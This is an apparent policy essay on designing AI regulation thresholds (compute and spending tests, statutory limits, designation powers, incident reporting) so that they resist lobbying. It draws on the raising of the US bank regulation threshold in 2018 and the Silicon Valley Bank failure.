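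In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. According to Bullock and colleagues, the measure eventually became obsolete, and the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. An agency that can change only a threshold's number may therefore be stuck with a measure that no longer works.

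Dodd-Frank let regulators raise the $50 billion threshold for some standards, but they never did. If they had been able to raise it for every standard and had moved it to $100 billion in 2014, as Tarullo suggested, Zions and the other banks below $100 billion would have had no reason to lobby Congress. The campaign would have lost its most sympathetic examples, though the 21 institutions between $100 billion and $250 billion would still have had reason to lobby.

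An upper limit would have made more difference at the OCC, which wrote its own $50 billion threshold for heightened standards and has proposed raising it to $700 billion. If a statute had capped that threshold at $100 billion, the OCC would have needed an act of Congress to raise it above that.

The statute also needs to set minimum duties above the threshold, because a regulator that is free to vary the standards can weaken those duties without changing the threshold. Better Markets noted in 2015 that the Federal Reserve already had this freedom.

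The main drawback of fixed limits is that they may be wrong. If a dangerous capability came to need only 4 × 10^24 operations, a lower limit of 10^25 would stop the agency from covering models that had it. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a more flexible limit, a purpose clause that describes which models future updates may cover. Their example covers models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. They meant it mainly to reassure legislators who fear that an agency will overreach. A legislature could also use such a clause to prevent weakening, by forbidding the agency to exempt any model that still carries the named risk.

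### Legal limits on agency updates

Even an agency with clear authority may take a long time to act. It normally has to propose a change, take public comments, answer them, and wait 30 to 60 days after publishing the final rule. Bullock and colleagues estimate that it takes several months to several years to get from proposal to final rule, and White House review of major rules typically adds several months. Agencies can skip some steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department waived the waiting period in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline.

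Courts are another obstacle. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now accept an agency's reading only if they find it persuasive. The Institute for Law & AI paper illustrates this with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, but a court upheld the department's decision in 2011 under the old rule. The department would have a weaker case today, because the statute never explicitly told it to define the term.

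Congress can avoid this problem by explicitly authorizing an agency to set and change an AI threshold. But authority to change a compute threshold may not allow the agency to replace it with a capability test, which it would need to do if developers learned to build dangerous models with little compute.

Broader authority also creates legal risk. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance, and choosing which AI systems to regulate could be such a matter. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test has been easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. A clear purpose clause would probably help with both doctrines.

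In practice, these limits make it riskier for a federal agency to lower a threshold than to raise it, because companies that become covered have a reason to sue. Companies released by a higher threshold don't, and members of the public often struggle to show the specific injury that federal courts require.

### Findings before an increase

A statute could require an agency to publish its findings before it raises a threshold. The agency would have to state which developers and models the change would exempt, what those models can do, and why the duties are no longer needed for them.

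The 2018 changes give little reason to rely on disclosure alone. Congress raised the threshold even though it already had a Congressional Research Service report setting out the options of keeping the $50 billion threshold, eliminating it, raising it or changing who was covered, and the Congressional Budget Office had warned that the bill would slightly increase the risk of a crisis. *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (Hou and Warusawitharana, 2018) analyzed how fixed dollar thresholds affect the reach of stricter supervision, but the Federal Reserve published it too late, eight weeks after the Act became law.

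The Federal Reserve explained its 2019 rule at length but still loosened the standards for banks whose distress, by its own staff's estimate, could seriously damage the economy.

Requiring an agency to reach a specific finding before it weakens a threshold would protect the threshold better than requiring only an explanation. If the Federal Reserve could have relaxed a standard only after finding that the failure of any bank it released would not seriously harm the economy, its own estimate would have made that finding hard to defend. But a strict test can also block a justified increase in an AI threshold, especially if the agency knows too little about the models in question.

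### Designating firms below the threshold

An agency with designation power can apply the stricter duties to a single company or model below the threshold. The European Commission has this power over AI models, and the Federal Reserve has a broader version for bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets.

A discretionary power to apply stricter rules protects the public only to the extent that the regulator uses it. Once SVB passed $100 billion, the Federal Reserve could have ordered yearly stress tests and monthly liquidity tests, but it left SVB in the lightest category, under rules the Fed had recently loosened.

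This power did not cover Signature or First Republic, which had no holding company. Before the 2018 Act passed, the Congressional Research Service had told Congress that it could extend the stricter rules to such banks. An AI law should let the agency designate any developer, whatever its legal form or revenue.

Legislators could make it harder for an agency to do nothing. For example, they could give it 90 days to announce whether it would designate a developer that grew very quickly or whose model did well on tests of dangerous capabilities. A similar rule for banks could have forced a decision about Silicon Valley Bank during its rapid growth, before interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve might still have declined to designate the bank, but it would have had to defend that choice publicly.

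The main cost of designation is litigation, like the lawsuit that freed MetLife.

### Basic duties at every size

If some duties apply to every developer, raising a threshold can reduce a company's duties but can't end them. Bank law works roughly this way, adding duties at many thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* lists stricter governance and auditing rules at $500 million in assets and again at $1 billion, far below the thresholds for the enhanced standards.

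Basic duties produced information about the three banks that failed in 2023, such as SVB's public filings, though they didn't save the banks. The closest AI equivalent would be requiring every developer of a general-purpose model to report serious incidents and its training compute. These reports would help regulators notice when a threshold was too high.

However, such duties could cover thousands of small developers, including people who make minor changes to open-weight models, so compliance would have to be very cheap. Arnold and Bernardo recommend lighter tiers and explicit exemptions for groups such as small businesses, because moving the threshold is often a poor way to help one group. An exemption can relieve startups without also releasing larger companies, though companies will also lobby over who qualifies.

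### Scheduled reviews and reviews after incidents

A law can require the agency to review its thresholds on fixed dates, so that an outdated figure doesn't stay in place through neglect. A formal review in 2014 would have given Tarullo's $100 billion proposal official consideration before the banks' campaign for $250 billion grew stronger. It might have led to a compromise, although Congress could have ignored it. The drawback of fixed dates is that companies know when to lobby. A law can reduce that advantage by also requiring a review after any serious incident, when a higher threshold would be hard to defend.

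In banking, an inspector general already conducts this kind of review after a costly failure. The review of SVB led only to recommendations about supervision, because that is what the law requires the inspector general to examine. An AI law should explicitly require the reviewer to determine whether the developer was below a threshold and whether a different threshold would have covered it. The agency would also need the power to act on the findings.

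### The case against fixed thresholds

Zywicki argues that fixed thresholds attract lobbying because they create obvious winners and losers. One example is the Durbin Amendment, the part of Dodd-Frank that caps debit-card fees. Its sponsors first wanted to cover banks above $1 billion in assets but raised the threshold to $10 billion to win votes.

The paper also cites evidence that thresholds change how banks behave. Alvero, Ando and Xiao estimated that crossing $50 billion cost a bank about $4.16 million a year in compliance, or 0.11% of its profits. They found that banks held their assets down to stay below the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds, but not to stay below other round numbers such as $20 billion or $40 billion, so the rules are the likely reason. The estimated cost is small for a bank of that size, but avoiding it for one year would save about eight times what SVB spent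 on federal lobbying before the 2018 Act.

Some of Zywicki's examples, however, are thresholds that have not been raised. Banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, and Congress has never adjusted that figure for inflation. If it had, the figure would be $75,000 to $80,000 today. Large retailers' lobby groups oppose indexing the Durbin threshold because the fee cap saves merchants money. A threshold seems to last longer when an organized group benefits from it. Section 165 mainly benefited the general public, who had no comparable lobby. Outside auditors could defend an AI threshold as the retailers defend Durbin's, since they would be paid for the work the law requires, although they would also have a reason to defend audits that achieved little.

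Zywicki prefers supervision based on measured risk, with duties that increase gradually, and considers it less vulnerable to political pressure. The bank evidence supports only part of this. Gradual duties would reduce both the cliff effect and the reward for moving any one threshold. But the Federal Reserve's 2019 categories already used four measures of risk besides total assets, and SVB was still placed in the category with the lightest requirements. Relying more on regulators' judgment also shifts lobbying from Congress to an agency, where it gets less public attention. For thresholds that remain, Zywicki recommends indexing, periodic statutory review and public reports on whether they work.

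### Regulating developers by their spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep a threshold but apply it to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They argue mainly that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better because it used more computing power to reason before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have been below SB 1047's compute threshold. A spending threshold would still cover OpenAI. The company's duties could also address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee.

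Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, because companies change more slowly than models do and because legislators can follow spending more easily. Fewer updates would give lobbyists fewer openings. But section 165 also regulated companies by size, and Congress raised its threshold fivefold. AI spending has also grown quickly since Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025. At Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, $1 billion paid for about nine days of compute and infrastructure, though some of that was used to serve customers. The $1 billion threshold could soon cover companies far behind the leaders, and those companies would have the same complaint as the regional banks.

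They discuss two objections themselves. A company might divide its spending among affiliates, but bank regulators already have tests for common control, and evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. The more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. The two authors admit that they don't have "any very good answer" for these companies. A law could partly solve this problem by combining the spending threshold with a compute threshold.

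### Combining the measures

A law with two tests is harder for lobbyists to weaken if it covers developers that meet either test, rather than only those that meet both. Take a developer that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and spends $2 billion a year. If the law covers developers above 10^26 operations *and* $1 billion in spending, raising the spending threshold to $3 billion exempts this company. If the law joins the two tests with *or*, lobbyists have to get both thresholds raised. But an *or* test covers more companies from the start, including some that pose little risk.

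Suppose a federal law used the *or* test, with dollar figures indexed to prices. An agency could set the compute threshold between 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations and could also designate any developer below that threshold. Every developer would have to report serious incidents, and stricter state laws would stay in force. The table shows how well this law would withstand several attempts to weaken it.

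| Attempt | What stands in the way | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agency tries to raise the compute threshold to 10^27 | The statute's upper limit | Congress can raise the limit |
| The agency raises it to 3 × 10^26 | It must first find that the released models pose little risk | A poor finding may stand if nobody is able to sue |
| The agency counts training compute narrowly | The spending test still covers large developers | Small developers with efficient models escape |
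| The agency refuses to designate a risky developer | It must publish its decision by a deadline | It can still refuse |
| Congress raises both thresholds | Incident reports and state laws remain | Congress can repeal or displace those too |

A similar law for banks could have indexed the $50 billion threshold, let regulators raise it no higher than $100 billion, and covered banks without holding companies. SVB would have come under the automatic standards when it passed $100 billion in December 2020, if not earlier. Signature and First Republic would have been covered too. But that assumes Congress would have left the law alone. Banks between $100 billion and $250 billion would have had just as much reason to lobby, and the 67 senators who voted for the 2018 Act could also have voted to repeal these safeguards. The safeguards' best chance of surviving would have come from regulators' power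 to release banks like Zions without Congress, which would have left the larger regional banks to argue for $250 billion on their own.
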